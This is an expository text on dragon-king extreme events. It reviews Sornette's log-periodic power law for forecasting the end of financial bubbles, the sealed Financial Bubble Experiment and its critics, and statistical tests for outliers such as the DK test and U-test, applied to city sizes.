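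This is probably the clearest physical example of a dragon king. The final crack is so large because it kept running where all the others had stopped, and researchers can break another specimen to check. The energy distributions from different stages of a specimen's life had the same shape, so the sizes of the small cracks gave no warning of the final break, but the pace of energy release can. Sornette reports that when engineers steadily raised the stress on carbon-composite pressure tanks for rockets, the release of sound energy accelerated in bursts. He says the European aerospace industry routinely uses a model of this acceleration to judge the reliability of composite structures. As with the two chaotic circuits, calibration is possible because the trials can be repeated, in this case by destroying several similar tanks.

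### Other triggers of extra growth

In trading, crowding can trigger a runaway event. Sornette and Ouillon summarize work by Johnson and Tivnan on a version of the minority game, a simulation in which traders compete and those who choose the less popular side win. When there are more traders than strategies, many hold the same one. If that strategy starts to win, they all activate it and buy or sell together, causing an extreme move in demand. During the move, demand follows the number of active traders almost mechanically, which makes it more predictable than in normal trading. The move soon ends because most traders are now on the same side, and the majority loses.

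For cities, Yukalov and Sornette propose a steep difference in attraction as the trigger. Their model in *Statistical Outliers and Dragon-Kings as Bose-Condensed Droplets* borrows from the physics of very cold atoms, which collect in the lowest available energy level. People stand in for atoms and cities for energy levels, and a city's attraction falls exponentially with its rank. If the fall is gentle, all the cities follow one approximate power law. Above a critical steepness, the largest city no longer fits that law and has to be treated separately, as Paris was. If the fall is steeper still, the second-largest city separates too. The model can describe when a city is exceptional, but it can't give a warning because it describes equilibrium and doesn't include time.

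Golosovsky and Solomon tracked how 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s gained citations over time. Most gained citations in proportion to those they already had, with a large random component. The few with more than about 1,500 citations lay above the power law, and their growth had been unusually strong and steady. In principle, someone could have noticed that steadiness before these papers reached their final totals.

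### Why a warning might exist

Sornette compares a late-stage bubble to a ruler balanced upright on a fingertip. Any small disturbance, such as a draught or a twitch, will bring it down, so an explanation of the fall should focus on the instability rather than the particular disturbance. The same reasoning suggests that forecasters should measure instability, because they can't foresee which piece of bad news will start a crash but may be able to see the market becoming more unstable over the preceding months.

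The argument fits the fibre cable, where damage builds up and never heals. It is weaker for a market, where investors can sell early, new money can arrive and a central bank can intervene. Even if every crash followed a period of accelerating growth, some such periods could still end without a crash. A forecaster has to know how often that happens, and can't learn it from a collection of famous crashes.

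### The log-periodic power law

The formula that Sornette's group uses to date the end of bubbles adds oscillations to an accelerating curve. Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, write it as

$$\ln p(t) = A + B(t_c - t)^{m}\left[1 + C\cos\big(\omega \ln(t_c - t) + \phi\big)\right],$$

where $p(t)$ is the price at time $t$. It has seven adjustable parameters.

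| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $t_c$ | Critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end |
| $A$ | Logarithm of the price that the curve reaches at $t_c$ |
| $B$ | Negative number that sets how far the price still is below that level |
| $m$ | Exponent between 0 and 1; a smaller value concentrates the rise closer to $t_c$ |
| $C$ | Size of the oscillations relative to the accelerating part |
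| $\omega$ | How many oscillations fit in as $t_c$ approaches |
| $\phi$ | Shift that moves the peaks and troughs in time |

The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so each cycle is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, $e^{2\pi/\omega}$. Earlier studies of crashes gave typical values of 0.33 ± 0.18 for $m$ and 6.36 ± 1.56 for $\omega$. With $\omega = 6.36$ the factor is about 2.7, so an oscillation that peaks 270 days before $t_c$ peaks again at about 100, 37 and 14 days before it. These shrinking cycles are meant to help estimate $t_c$.

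The theory behind the formula assumes that investors know a crash is possible. Let $h$ be the hazard rate, the chance per day of a crash that has not yet happened, and let $\kappa$ be the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy. Investors will hold the asset only if its expected rise compensates them for this risk, so until a crash happens, the price must rise by a fraction $\kappa h$ per day. If a crash would destroy 25% of the price and has a 0.4% chance of happening today, the price should rise by 0.1% today if there is no crash. The required rise grows with the hazard rate, which would explain why prices climb fastest just before they fall.

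The hazard rises because traders copy one another. In the model, each trader is either a buyer or a seller and weighs the choices of neighbours against a random opinion of their own. As copying strengthens toward a critical level, a small nudge can sway more and more of the crowd. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, who built the model, assume that copying strengthens steadily and that the hazard grows with the crowd's sensitivity to such nudges, but Brée and Joseph point out that they do not justify these assumptions. The oscillations require a special hierarchical network, built by repeatedly replacing each link between two traders with a diamond of four links.

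This curve differs from the one in the earlier table because the hazard becomes infinite but the price does not. If the hazard follows the runaway equation with $\delta$ above 1, $h$ is proportional to $(t_c - t)^{-1/\delta}$, and the total hazard up to $t_c$ is finite. The price therefore reaches a finite peak with an infinite slope, and $m$ equals $1 - 1/\delta$. A typical $m$ of one third corresponds to $\delta = 1.5$.

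A finite total hazard also leaves some chance that the market reaches $t_c$ without a crash. Sornette therefore says his method predicts the end of a bubble, which may be a plateau or a slow decline rather than a crash. This is consistent with the theory, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because nearly every market eventually stops accelerating.

### Early forecasts and the 2008 oil peak

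Sornette's best-known success is his forecast of the 2008 oil price peak. He and his colleagues analysed the price in June, while it was still climbing, and it peaked on 3 July. Sornette and Ouillon cite this as a forecast reported before the event. They also describe later work by Akaev and colleagues, who concluded that the collapse could have been predicted up to a year ahead, but that claim was made in hindsight and doesn't count as a second successful forecast. In his 2009 summary, Sornette does not give the dates the group had forecast, which readers would need to judge how precise the forecast was.

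The same summary lists several other forecasts. In January 1999 Johansen and Sornette predicted that Japan's Nikkei index would rise 50% that year, and it rose more than 49%. In October 2007 Sornette told a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm that a bubble in Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong would end in early 2008. The index fell 20% about a month later, and more than 65% over the next six months. He counts this as a success, although the first big fall came before the forecast date.

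These stories are impressive, but Sornette selected them himself after most of the outcomes were known. Calculating a success rate would require a list of all the forecasts.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

To address this problem, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) began sealing their forecasts in November 2009, in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. They wrote each forecast in a private document and published its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the document. Six months later they released all the documents, so they could not edit a forecast unnoticed or hide a failure. Keeping the forecasts private until then also avoided influencing the market.

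To make a forecast, they scanned thousands of price series and fitted the formula to many overlapping stretches of each one. They kept the assets with the strongest patterns, fitted the formula again to artificial series with similar noise, and collected all the estimated end dates. The middle 60% and middle 90% of these dates gave two forecast windows.

The first round covered four assets.

| Asset | 60% window | What happened |
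|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped inside the window; an 11% fall came about two weeks after even the wider window had closed |
| European corporate bond index | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed from 20% to 9% a year before the forecast; the largest later fall was 0.7% |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days began inside the window |
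| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall began inside the window, then the price rebounded |

The group counted Brazil and gold as hits, said that the bond bubble had ended before the forecast, and called cotton a partial success or failure. A stricter judge would accept gold, hesitate over Brazil, and count bonds and probably cotton as false alarms. Both readings are possible because the group had not defined a hit beforehand and openly left that question for later work. Its evidence for Brazil, such as the share of days on which the price rose, is reasonable, but a critic could have cited the 11% fall instead and counted Brazil as a miss.

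The small share of successful fits might have hinted that the bond forecast was unreliable. The formula met the group's criteria in 69 of the 212 stretches of data tested for Brazil, but in only 11 of 619 for the bonds. The group later developed a "bubble index" that would have led it to reject the bond forecast. The index is a sensible improvement, but a filter designed after a miss will always make the old record look better.

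In the second round, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, identified seven bubbles and gave windows for four. One of the seven was in a gold futures contract priced in Swiss francs. They diagnosed this bubble on 12 May 2010, nine days after reporting that gold priced in dollars had left its bubble. The change of currency may explain the difference, but the two reports also show how hard it is to say when a bubble has ended.

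*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) reported the third round, which was much larger, with windows for 25 assets. The group gave at least 14 the top mark for timing and three the lowest (Taiwan's share index, Starbucks and United Rentals). The result looks strong at first glance.

This evidence is much weaker than 14 separate successes would be. Woodard and colleagues call their marks "somewhat subjective" and note that at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data. Share indices and commodities were falling together, so one well-timed or lucky call could produce many hits. Also, 23 of the 25 wider windows were already open on 10 November. An analyst who knew nothing about log-periodic oscillations, but predicted that these markets would fall soon because they had risen a lot, would also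 have done well that week.

The experiment was meant to show that forecasts could be more reliable than chance. Testing this would require drawing random windows of the same length for the same assets and counting how often they contained an equally large change. The sealed record shows that the group did not hide these failures, but without that comparison it does not show that the forecasts were better than chance.

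### Unstable fits and missed crashes

The oldest criticism of the formula is that its seven parameters let it fit a lot of noise. Laloux and colleagues raised this in 1999 and also noted that, of two crash forecasts published in advance, one had come true and the other had not. The number of parameters would matter less if the estimated crash date were stable, but Brée and Joseph found that it isn't.

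They fitted the formula to the Hang Seng index in Hong Kong from 1970 to 2008. For the bubble that ended in March 2000, the best fit had an average error of 711 index points and put the critical time 290 days away. Another fit had an error of 744 points, less than 5% worse, and put it 9 days away. The error jumps up and down as $\omega$ changes slightly, so a computer searching for the best fit can get stuck on a poor one.

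Brée and Joseph also objected to how Johansen and Sornette chose their data. For four of the eight Hang Seng bubbles, the earlier studies set the start between two months and three years after the lowest point following the previous crash, rather than at that point. Some of these later dates made sense, as when prices had been flat for years, but they followed no stated rule. The earlier studies also left out a 1981 crash that was about as severe as others they included.

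So Brée and Joseph used their own definition of a crash, a fall of at least 25% within 60 weekdays from the highest price in about a year. This gave 11 crashes, and in seven of them the best fit had $m$ and $\omega$ within the accepted ranges. Researchers had set those ranges after seeing eight of the 11 crashes, so only the other three, in 1981, 2000 and 2007, provide a fair test. Of these, only the 2007 crash had a best fit within the ranges.

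The fit for 2007 gave a critical date that matched the actual one, and Brée and Joseph were encouraged enough to recommend more work on probabilistic forecasts. But their data for each bubble ended at the peak. A forecaster in October 2007 would not have known that the market had just peaked, and would have been fitting the curve every week as the market rose, perhaps getting a different date each time.

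Another of their objections concerns the theory. Investors who demand compensation for the risk of a crash must always expect the price to rise, because a hazard can't be negative. Yet in 18 of 30 published cases the fitted curve fell for part of the bubble. To prevent this, the oscillations have to be small, with

$$|C| \le \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + \omega^2}},$$

or about 5% of the accelerating part for typical values. When Graf von Bothmer and Meister imposed this condition on the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, with $\omega$ between 7 and 13, their rule raised an alarm in only 65 of the 229 periods that a crash followed within a year. That is 28%. If the rule also raised an alarm in 28% of the quiet periods, it would be worthless, so even this modest figure needs a false-alarm rate beside it.

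Feigenbaum, in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, tested whether the oscillations were present by looking at daily price changes, which should oscillate if prices do. In the American S&P 500 index from 1980 to 1986, most of the run-up to the crash of October 1987, he found that the log-periodic part was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The test excluded the last year before the crash, so the pattern may have become clear only then, but in that case an investor at the end of 1986 had no reliable pattern to act on.

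### How Sornette and his colleagues reply

Some of the criticisms led to improvements. By 2006 Sornette and Zhou were requiring the hazard to stay positive, which removed the contradiction between the theory and the falling curves. The sealed experiment used many overlapping stretches of data instead of a hand-picked starting date, and reported a range of dates rather than a single day.

A computer can calculate $A$, $B$ and $C$ directly once it has the other parameters, but it must search for $t_c$, $m$, $\omega$ and $\phi$ by trial and error. In 2013, Filimonov and Sornette addressed the instability of this search by replacing the shifted cosine with a cosine and a sine, each with its own amplitude. These describe the same oscillation without $\phi$, which leaves three parameters to search for. The new form makes the best curve easier to find, but it still has seven parameters. It also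 doesn't help when two curves with very different dates fit almost equally well, as they did for Hong Kong in 2000.

Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999) wrote in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* that they knew of no major crash in the previous two decades that had followed an extended bubble but had no log-periodic pattern before it. When Ilinski offered the Russian crash of 1997 as a counterexample, they replied that the Russian index had shown nearly the same pattern as Wall Street and Hong Kong. If they were right, this answers the charge that the pattern is often absent before crashes. It does not rule out false alarms, because the pattern could also appear in dozens of markets that never crash.

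They also argued that the theory covers bubbles that end without a crash. This may be true, but it lets a forecaster count both a crash and a plateau as support. The defence would be stronger if the formula gave a different prediction for each, so that a plateau could sometimes count against the theory.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the method to the Tehran stock market, including the crash of 2020 and a bubble in 2023. Because this market is largely cut off from foreign investors, it is a useful test of whether the pattern is general. But both episodes ended before the paper appeared, so it can't show what the method would have forecast at the time.

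*Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) combines the log-periodic formula with measures of media hype and investor sentiment, and uses a neural network to turn them into a score for how bubble-like an asset is. The extra data could help, since prices alone don't show why people are buying. But the formula also supplies some of the labels used to train the network, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that either is right.

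*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) considers both versions among several ways to judge whether artificial intelligence is in a financial bubble. It uses the formula as a guide to rising crash risk, not to the date of a crash. It also warns that the hype-based version's results may come from overfitting to past data and may not carry over between sectors, and it calls for transparent validation. Sealed forecasts like those of 2009 and 2010 would be a better test than any study of past bubbles, if the forecasters also published their definition of a hit and compared their predicted windows with random ones.

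## How do statistical tests tell a dragon king from an ordinary large event?

To test for a dragon king, an analyst first assumes that every event above a threshold came from a single power law, the null model. The analyst then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that this power law would produce a largest event that stands out at least as much as the real one. Sornette and his colleagues usually declare a dragon king when the p-value is below 0.10, a lenient standard that one in ten datasets with no dragon king would meet by chance.

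Tests for dragon kings can easily handle an unknown power-law exponent. Testing is harder without knowing where the power law begins or how many of the largest events to suspect, and hardest when the ordinary events don't follow a power law at all.

### Weighted gaps

The tests start from the same fact as the maximum likelihood estimate of $\alpha$, that the log-sizes $Y = \ln(X/u)$ of power-law events follow an exponential distribution:

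$$P(Y > y) = P(X > u e^{y}) = e^{-\alpha y}.$$

The lifetimes of light bulbs that never age follow the same distribution. Suppose 20 bulbs are burning, and each has the same constant chance $\alpha$ of failing per hour. The first failure comes after $1/(20\alpha)$ hours on average. The next takes $1/(19\alpha)$ hours more, and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for an average of $1/\alpha$ hours. Multiplying each wait by the number of bulbs burning during it gives a weighted wait, and all 20 weighted waits have the same average, $1/\alpha$. They are also independent, because a bulb that has burned for a long time is no closer to failing than a new one.

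Log-sizes behave in the same way, with the largest event as the last bulb. Rank them so that $y_1 \ge y_2 \ge \dots \ge y_n$, and define the weighted gaps as

$$z_k = k\,(y_k - y_{k+1}) \ \text{ for } k < n, \qquad z_n = n\,y_n.$$

Under the null model, the weighted gaps are $n$ independent draws from one exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. A dragon king produces a weighted gap near the top of the ranking that is much larger than the others.

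### The DK test

In *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, Pisarenko and Sornette use these gaps to build the DK test. The analyst picks a number $r$ of suspects, the largest events in the record, and divides their average weighted gap by the average for the rest:

$$T = \frac{(z_1 + \dots + z_r)/r}{(z_{r+1} + \dots + z_n)/(n-r)}.$$

If there are no dragon kings, $T$ follows an F distribution with $2r$ and $2(n-r)$ degrees of freedom. This is the standard distribution for the ratio of two independent averages of this type, and the degrees of freedom reflect how many gaps went into each. The exponent cancels, because halving $\alpha$ doubles every gap in both averages. (Anyone who goes to the sources should know that Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, print the ratio of the two sums without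 the averaging. Only the averaged form follows this F distribution.)

With one suspect, the p-value has a simple formula:

$$p = \left(1 + \frac{T}{n-1}\right)^{-(n-1)}.$$

If the 19 lower weighted gaps in a record of 20 events average 1, the estimated exponent is 1 and $T$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest event to the second largest.

| Largest event ÷ second largest | T | p-value of the DK test | Chance of such a gap if α were known to be 1 |
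|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 26 | 3.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

An event ten times the size of any other in the record would therefore not be significant even at the 10% level. To be significant at 5%, it would have to be about 26 times as large as the second largest. A longer record would lower this threshold only slightly, to 20 times with an unlimited number of events. The exponent matters far more. With 20 events, 5% significance requires the largest event to be about five times the size of the second largest at $\alpha = 2$, but more than 3,000 times at $\alpha = 0.4$, Sornette's figure for wars. In very heavy-tailed data, the test has little chance of detecting a lone dragon king, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

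The test can also give a value of $T$ far below 1, which means that the largest events are too close in size, as they would be if something limited how large they could get. Pisarenko and Sornette call these "negative Dragon-Kings". They advise using only the top 20 to 30 events, because the formula multiplies the tiny gaps between small events by large ranks, which magnifies any departure from the power law among the small events.

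### The U-test

The DK test compares gaps with one another, while the U-test, which Pisarenko and Sornette introduced in the same paper, compares each event with a fitted curve. The analyst chooses a threshold and a number of suspects $r$ by looking at the plot, and then estimates the exponent without using the suspects' sizes. Filimonov and Sornette (2014), in *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*, give the estimate as

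$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{n-r}{r\,y_{r+1} + \sum_{k=r+1}^{n} y_k}.$$

The term $r\,y_{r+1}$ counts each suspect as at least as large as the largest non-suspect. Deleting the suspects instead would make the fitted tail too thin, so they would look more surprising than they should. Astronomers face the same problem when they check whether one extreme black hole collision fits with the rest. *Probing Extremal Gravitational-Wave Events with Coarse-Grained Likelihoods* (2021) explains that it is inconsistent to remove an event because it is the most extreme and then analyze the others as though it had been removed at random.

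After fitting the exponent, the analyst calculates how likely an ordinary sample is to have a largest event at least as large as the one observed, then does the same for the second-largest, and so on. For example, Great Britain had 194 cities with at least 50,300 inhabitants in 2008, and the fitted exponent without London was 1.502. London had 7.6 million people, about 151 times the threshold. The chance that any one ordinary city is at least that large is $151^{-1.502}$, or about 0.053%. The chance that at least one of 194 is that large is 9.8%, which just meets the 10% standard.

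This p-value treats the estimated exponent as if it were exact. With 193 cities, its standard error is about 0.11, and an exponent lower by that much would raise the p-value from 0.098 to 0.16. (Janczura and Weron's test, which puts a confidence band around the fitted curve, also depends on which part of the data the analyst fits.)

### Masking and swamping

Both tests require the analyst to specify how many events are suspect, and a wrong number can produce the wrong answer. One such error is masking, in which one outlier hides another. Suppose the largest of 20 events is only 10% bigger than the second largest, the second is 100 times as large as the third, and the other 18 weighted gaps average 1. The DK test gives a p-value of 0.94 with one suspect, because the top two events are so close together, and 0.004 with two.

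Swamping is the opposite error, in which a real outlier makes ordinary events look like outliers too. Suppose the largest event is 1,000 times the second largest and everything else is ordinary. Testing the top three events as a group gives a p-value of about 0.02, so all three count as outliers because the one large gap dominates the average.

Filimonov and Sornette simulated 100 ordinary log-sizes and added a single outlier at twice the largest. The DK test flagged the top 10 to 20 events, all but one of them ordinary. Testing the events one at a time avoids this problem but not masking. When the researchers added two outliers, at 2 and 2.2 times the largest ordinary log-size, the test missed the larger one but detected the smaller once they removed the larger.

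To fix this, Filimonov and Sornette tested each suspect separately in a sample with only the non-suspects, and required every suspect to be significant. They also required that the non-suspects contain no outlier. Wheatley and Sornette later pointed out that this version uses the wrong distribution for the individual tests. With three suspects, for instance, the largest is the maximum of three draws from the tail above the fourth-largest event, so under the null model its log-size should exceed that event's by $1.83/\alpha$ on average. Treating it as a single draw gives an expected excess of only $1/\alpha$.

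The two versions can also give very different results. On a pooled set of stock-market falls, the original test flagged up to 400 events and the modified one flagged none. Filimonov and Sornette attributed the lack of detections to the modified test's lack of power. That is plausible, but an analyst who discounts negative results in this way also needs a reason to trust the positive ones.

### Working inward, outward or all at once

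Wheatley and Sornette looked for a method that would not require the analyst to know the number of outliers beforehand. Their preferred statistic, the max-robust-sum, divides the log-size of the suspect by the sum of the smaller log-sizes:

$$T_j = \frac{y_j}{y_{m+1} + y_{m+2} + \dots + y_n}.$$

Here $j$ is the suspect's rank and $m$ is the largest number of outliers the analyst thinks possible. The denominator leaves out the top $m$ events, so a second outlier can't inflate it and hide the first. The older max-sum statistic includes every event from rank $j$ down in its denominator. The related sum-robust-sum statistic adds up the log-sizes of several suspects in the numerator. No simple formula gives the p-values for the trimmed versions, so Wheatley and Sornette estimated them using 50,000 simulated ordinary samples. The same simulations work for every exponent because $\alpha$ cancels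 here too.

The analyst can apply these statistics inward or outward. An inward test begins with the largest event. If it is significant, the analyst removes it and tests the next largest, stopping at the first event that is not significant. An outward test sets aside all events larger than the $m$-th largest and tests that one first. If it is not significant, the analyst moves to the next larger event. Once an event is significant, it and all larger events count as outliers.

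Outward testing works well for a group of outliers because it reaches the jump between the ordinary events and the group before the outliers can mask one another. But any of its up to $m$ tests can produce a false alarm by chance, so each test has to be stricter. With 50 events and $m = 10$, an overall false-alarm rate of 10% requires a level of 1.8% for each max-sum test. Inward testing needs no such correction because it can produce a false alarm only if its first test does.

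A mixture model handles all the events at once. It describes the log-sizes as a blend of an exponential population and a second population of extremes around some typical log-size $\mu$:

$$f(y) = (1-w)\,\alpha e^{-\alpha y} + w\,\phi(y;\mu,\sigma).$$

The bell curve $\phi$ has width $\sigma$, and $w$ is the share of events that belong to the second population. The analyst fits both this model and the plain exponential, then uses the ratio of their likelihoods to test whether the second population improves the fit by more than chance would explain. The estimated number of outliers is $nw$, and the model gives each event a probability of belonging to the second population. Li and colleagues note that the second population could have a shape other than a bell curve.

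Another option is to track how the estimated exponent changes as the largest events are excluded. *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (2018) plots a maximum likelihood estimate that ignores the $k_0$ largest events. If there are no outliers, the plot is flat apart from random variation. Instead of relying on visual judgement of the plot, the paper uses a sequence of formal tests to choose $k_0$ automatically.

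### Results on simulated data

Wheatley and Sornette compared the methods on simulated samples, where they knew whether outliers were present. Each sample had 50 events, with $\alpha = 1$ for the ordinary ones. They repeated each case 5,000 times with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows the share of samples in which each method flagged at least one outlier.

| What the sample contained | Inward max-robust-sum | Outward max-sum | Mixture model |
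|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| One outlier | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| A cluster of five outliers | 4% | 91% | 95% |
| Five outliers of widely different sizes | 95% | 96% | 63% |

The single outlier was about 1,100 times the threshold and about 15 times the typical largest of the other 49 events. Even so, the best of these three methods missed it more than a third of the time. The mixture model did no better than chance, because a single event from a second population is hard to distinguish from an unusually large event from the first.

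The inward test detects a cluster only 4% of the time, which is less often than it reports an outlier in samples that have none. The five clustered events were each only about 150 times the threshold, and an ordinary sample of 50 has a largest event at least that big 29% of the time. The inward test therefore finds the largest event unremarkable and stops, without taking into account that there are five events of this size, when the power law predicts an average of about a third of an event per sample. The mixture model and the outward test can use that information. The inward test's rate is even lower than with no outliers because the cluster kept the largest event close to 150 times the threshold, whereas an ordinary maximum is occasionally much bigger.

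The methods also differed in the number of outliers they flagged. In data with no outliers, the outward max-sum test typically flagged six events when it gave a false alarm, while the inward test flagged one. For the cluster of five, the mixture model usually got the number exactly right.

Wheatley and Sornette recommend a mixture model when the suspected outliers form a cluster, and an inward test when there is a single event or a few events of different sizes. This is sensible if the analyst has a reason to expect a cluster before seeing the data, but usually the analyst notices the cluster in a plot of the same data being tested. Someone who tries all three methods on an ordinary sample and keeps the most significant result could have a false-alarm rate as high as 35%, depending on how much the methods overlap. *Multiple outlier detection in samples with exponential & Pareto tails* (Sornette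 and Wei, 2026) again recommends the two trimmed statistics for their overall resistance to masking and swamping, but a more resistant statistic does not remove the problem of choosing a test after seeing the data.

### When the power law is the wrong null model

All the p-values so far assume that the ordinary events follow a power law. If their true distribution has a heavier tail, large events are more common than the analyst thinks, and perfectly ordinary ones will look like dragon kings. Wheatley and Sornette measured this with log-sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution,

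$$P(Y > y) = e^{-(y/\tau)^{\kappa}}.$$

The distribution is exponential when $\kappa = 1$ and has a heavier tail when $\kappa$ is below 1. Samples of 30 events were drawn with no outliers, and the three largest events in each were tested at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

At $\kappa \approx 0.6$, the true rate was between 30% and 50%, depending on the statistic. Checking the fit first helps little at this sample size. Even a test designed to distinguish this particular Weibull distribution from an exponential failed to reject the exponential half the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common general check of fit, did worse.

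The error in the null model is also sizable. If both distributions have an average log-size of 1, events above 1,000 times the threshold are about 17 times as common under the Weibull distribution as under the power law. Thirty observations often include too few far-tail events to reveal this difference.

The most serious weakness of the tests is probably that a low p-value does not show whether the largest events are dragon kings. It means only that the whole sample is unlikely to have come from one power law. That could be because a second mechanism produced the largest events, which would make them dragon kings, or because a single mechanism produced all the events with a distribution that isn't a power law.

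The error can also make some tests miss real outliers. If $\kappa$ is between 1 and 1.5, the ordinary tail is thinner than the analyst assumes, and the max-sum and related statistics lose power, while the DK test gains some. In this range, with three real outliers in the sample, a test of fit would fail to reject the exponential 60% to 80% of the time.

### Where the tail begins

According to a standard theorem of extreme value theory, the tails of a very broad range of distributions come close to either an exponential or a power law above a high enough threshold. Restricting a test to the largest events should therefore make the null model more accurate. But the theorem does not give the threshold, and how quickly a tail approaches its limiting form depends on the unknown distribution.

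In real data, the survival curve on logarithmic axes often bends before it straightens. If the threshold is low enough to include the bend, the fitted line is too shallow, and a dragon king may fall on or below it.

Wheatley and Sornette repeat the test at many thresholds, for example with the top ten events, then the top eleven, and so on up to the top hundred. Because picking the lowest p-value from such a series will often identify a dragon king by chance, they require a run of significant results at consecutive thresholds. For samples of 10 to 100 events, their rule of thumb is a run of at least one-tenth of the sample size, so a sample of 50 events needs five in a row.

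They base the rule on simulations and describe it as rough. It screens out results that are significant by chance at one threshold but not at the next. But the consecutive tests share almost all of their data, so five significant results are not five independent confirmations. An enormous event produced by chance will be at the top of every sample in the series. The rule also can't correct a null model that is wrong throughout the range.

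Testing an earthquake also requires choosing a region, because a large earthquake might look extreme compared with others on the same fault but ordinary compared with those in the whole country. In *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, Li and Sornette (2025) drew boundaries around dense clusters of earthquakes, checked that the clusters stayed much the same as the density cutoff changed, and then applied the inward max-robust-sum test. For the Haicheng earthquake of 1975 in northern China, the p-values were between 0.003 and 0.01 across a stable range of cutoffs when they compared it with earlier earthquakes, and up to 0.09 when they used later ones or both. They advise caution about the lower p-values because there were few earlier earthquakes from which to build the null model.

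### Events that prompt their own test

Analysts usually test an event because it looked extreme, and the p-value does not account for this selection. Under the null model, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of ordinary records have a p-value below 0.05. Suppose analysts run the DK test only when the largest event stands out enough to give a p-value of 0.11 or less, the figure for the tenfold gap in the example above. About 44% of the ordinary records they test would then be significant at the 5% level.

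A related bias makes estimates of risk too high when a record ends with the event that prompted the study. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) addresses this bias in the rainfall record from Maiquetía, Venezuela, which statisticians analyzed because extraordinary rain caused a disaster there in December 1999. The paper corrects for the bias by assuming that researchers would have stopped collecting data as soon as one day's rainfall exceeded 282 mm, and finds that ignoring such a rule can greatly change the results.

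Leaving out the triggering event biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) considers replacing the size of the triggering event with the threshold that triggered the study. The bias of this estimate always lies between the bias from including the event at its actual size and the bias from excluding it.

Such corrections require a definite stopping rule, and a researcher prompted by a striking catastrophe may not have had one. It is safer to choose the records, the threshold and the test before looking at the largest events. This is nearly impossible for historical catastrophes, because researchers already know which ones were the largest.

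### London, Moscow and Paris

City populations suit the tests because data are plentiful and many countries can be compared. Pisarenko and Sornette applied both tests to cities in 13 countries and to agglomerations (cities together with their continuous suburbs) in six. They counted a p-value below 0.10 as evidence of a dragon king.

| Data | Places above the threshold | Exponent α | Lowest p-value in the U-test | Dragon kings in the DK test |
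|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cities | 194 | 1.50 | 0.098 | London |
| British agglomerations | 116 | 0.98 | 0.52 | None |
| Russian cities | 63 | 1.56 | 0.21 | Moscow and St Petersburg |
| French cities | 39 | 1.84 | 0.12 | None |
| French agglomerations | 37 | 1.33 | 0.145 | Paris |
| German cities | 55 | 1.32 | 0.43 | None |
| German cities, higher threshold | 15 | 4.54 | 0.0006 | The four largest |
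| US agglomerations | 39 | 1.29 | 0.27 | None |
| US agglomerations, higher threshold | 14 | 2.82 | 0.099 | New York, Los Angeles and Chicago |

The headline results were that London was a dragon king, as were Moscow and St Petersburg together and Paris as an agglomeration, and that Germany had none. The U-test supported only London, and only just. It may have missed the Russian pair partly because the survival curve for Russian cities bends downward, so a straight line fits it poorly. Pisarenko and Sornette say that a lognormal distribution might be more appropriate there, in which case their DK test would not apply. (A lognormal tail is thinner, so Moscow would probably stand out even more against it.)

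Whether a city counts as a dragon king can depend on where its boundaries are drawn. London is a dragon king as a city but not as an agglomeration, and Paris is one only as an agglomeration. Adding suburbs changes the size of every place in the country, and for Britain it also lowered the exponent from 1.50 to 0.98. This raised the chance of an eightfold gap between the largest and second-largest places from 4% to 13%. There is a good case for including the suburbs of Paris, since the administrative city has only 2.2 million of the agglomeration's 10.1 million inhabitants. But the same argument applies to London, which is no longer a dragon king when its suburbs are included.

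The result depends just as much on the threshold, which sets how many events the test includes. Germany has no dragon kings when the test covers its 55 largest cities, but four when it covers only the 15 largest. In the smaller sample, the fitted exponent is 4.54, which makes the ordinary tail so thin that almost any big city would exceed the size it predicts. The three American dragon kings likewise appear only when the analyst compares them with a few of the places just below them. Pisarenko and Sornette suggest defining a dragon king relative to a stated number of smaller events. This makes the choice of sample explicit, but whether Berlin is a dragon king still depends on how many other cities the analyst includes.

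Testing many countries also makes a false alarm more likely. At the main thresholds, the DK test found dragon kings among the cities of two of the 13 countries, Britain and Russia. If city sizes in every country followed a perfect power law, 13 independent tests at the 10% level would produce 1.3 false alarms on average, and two or more 38% of the time. The Paris agglomeration is better evidence, with a DK-test p-value of 0.007. The chance of at least one p-value that low in tests of six countries is about 4%, without adjusting for the choice of threshold.

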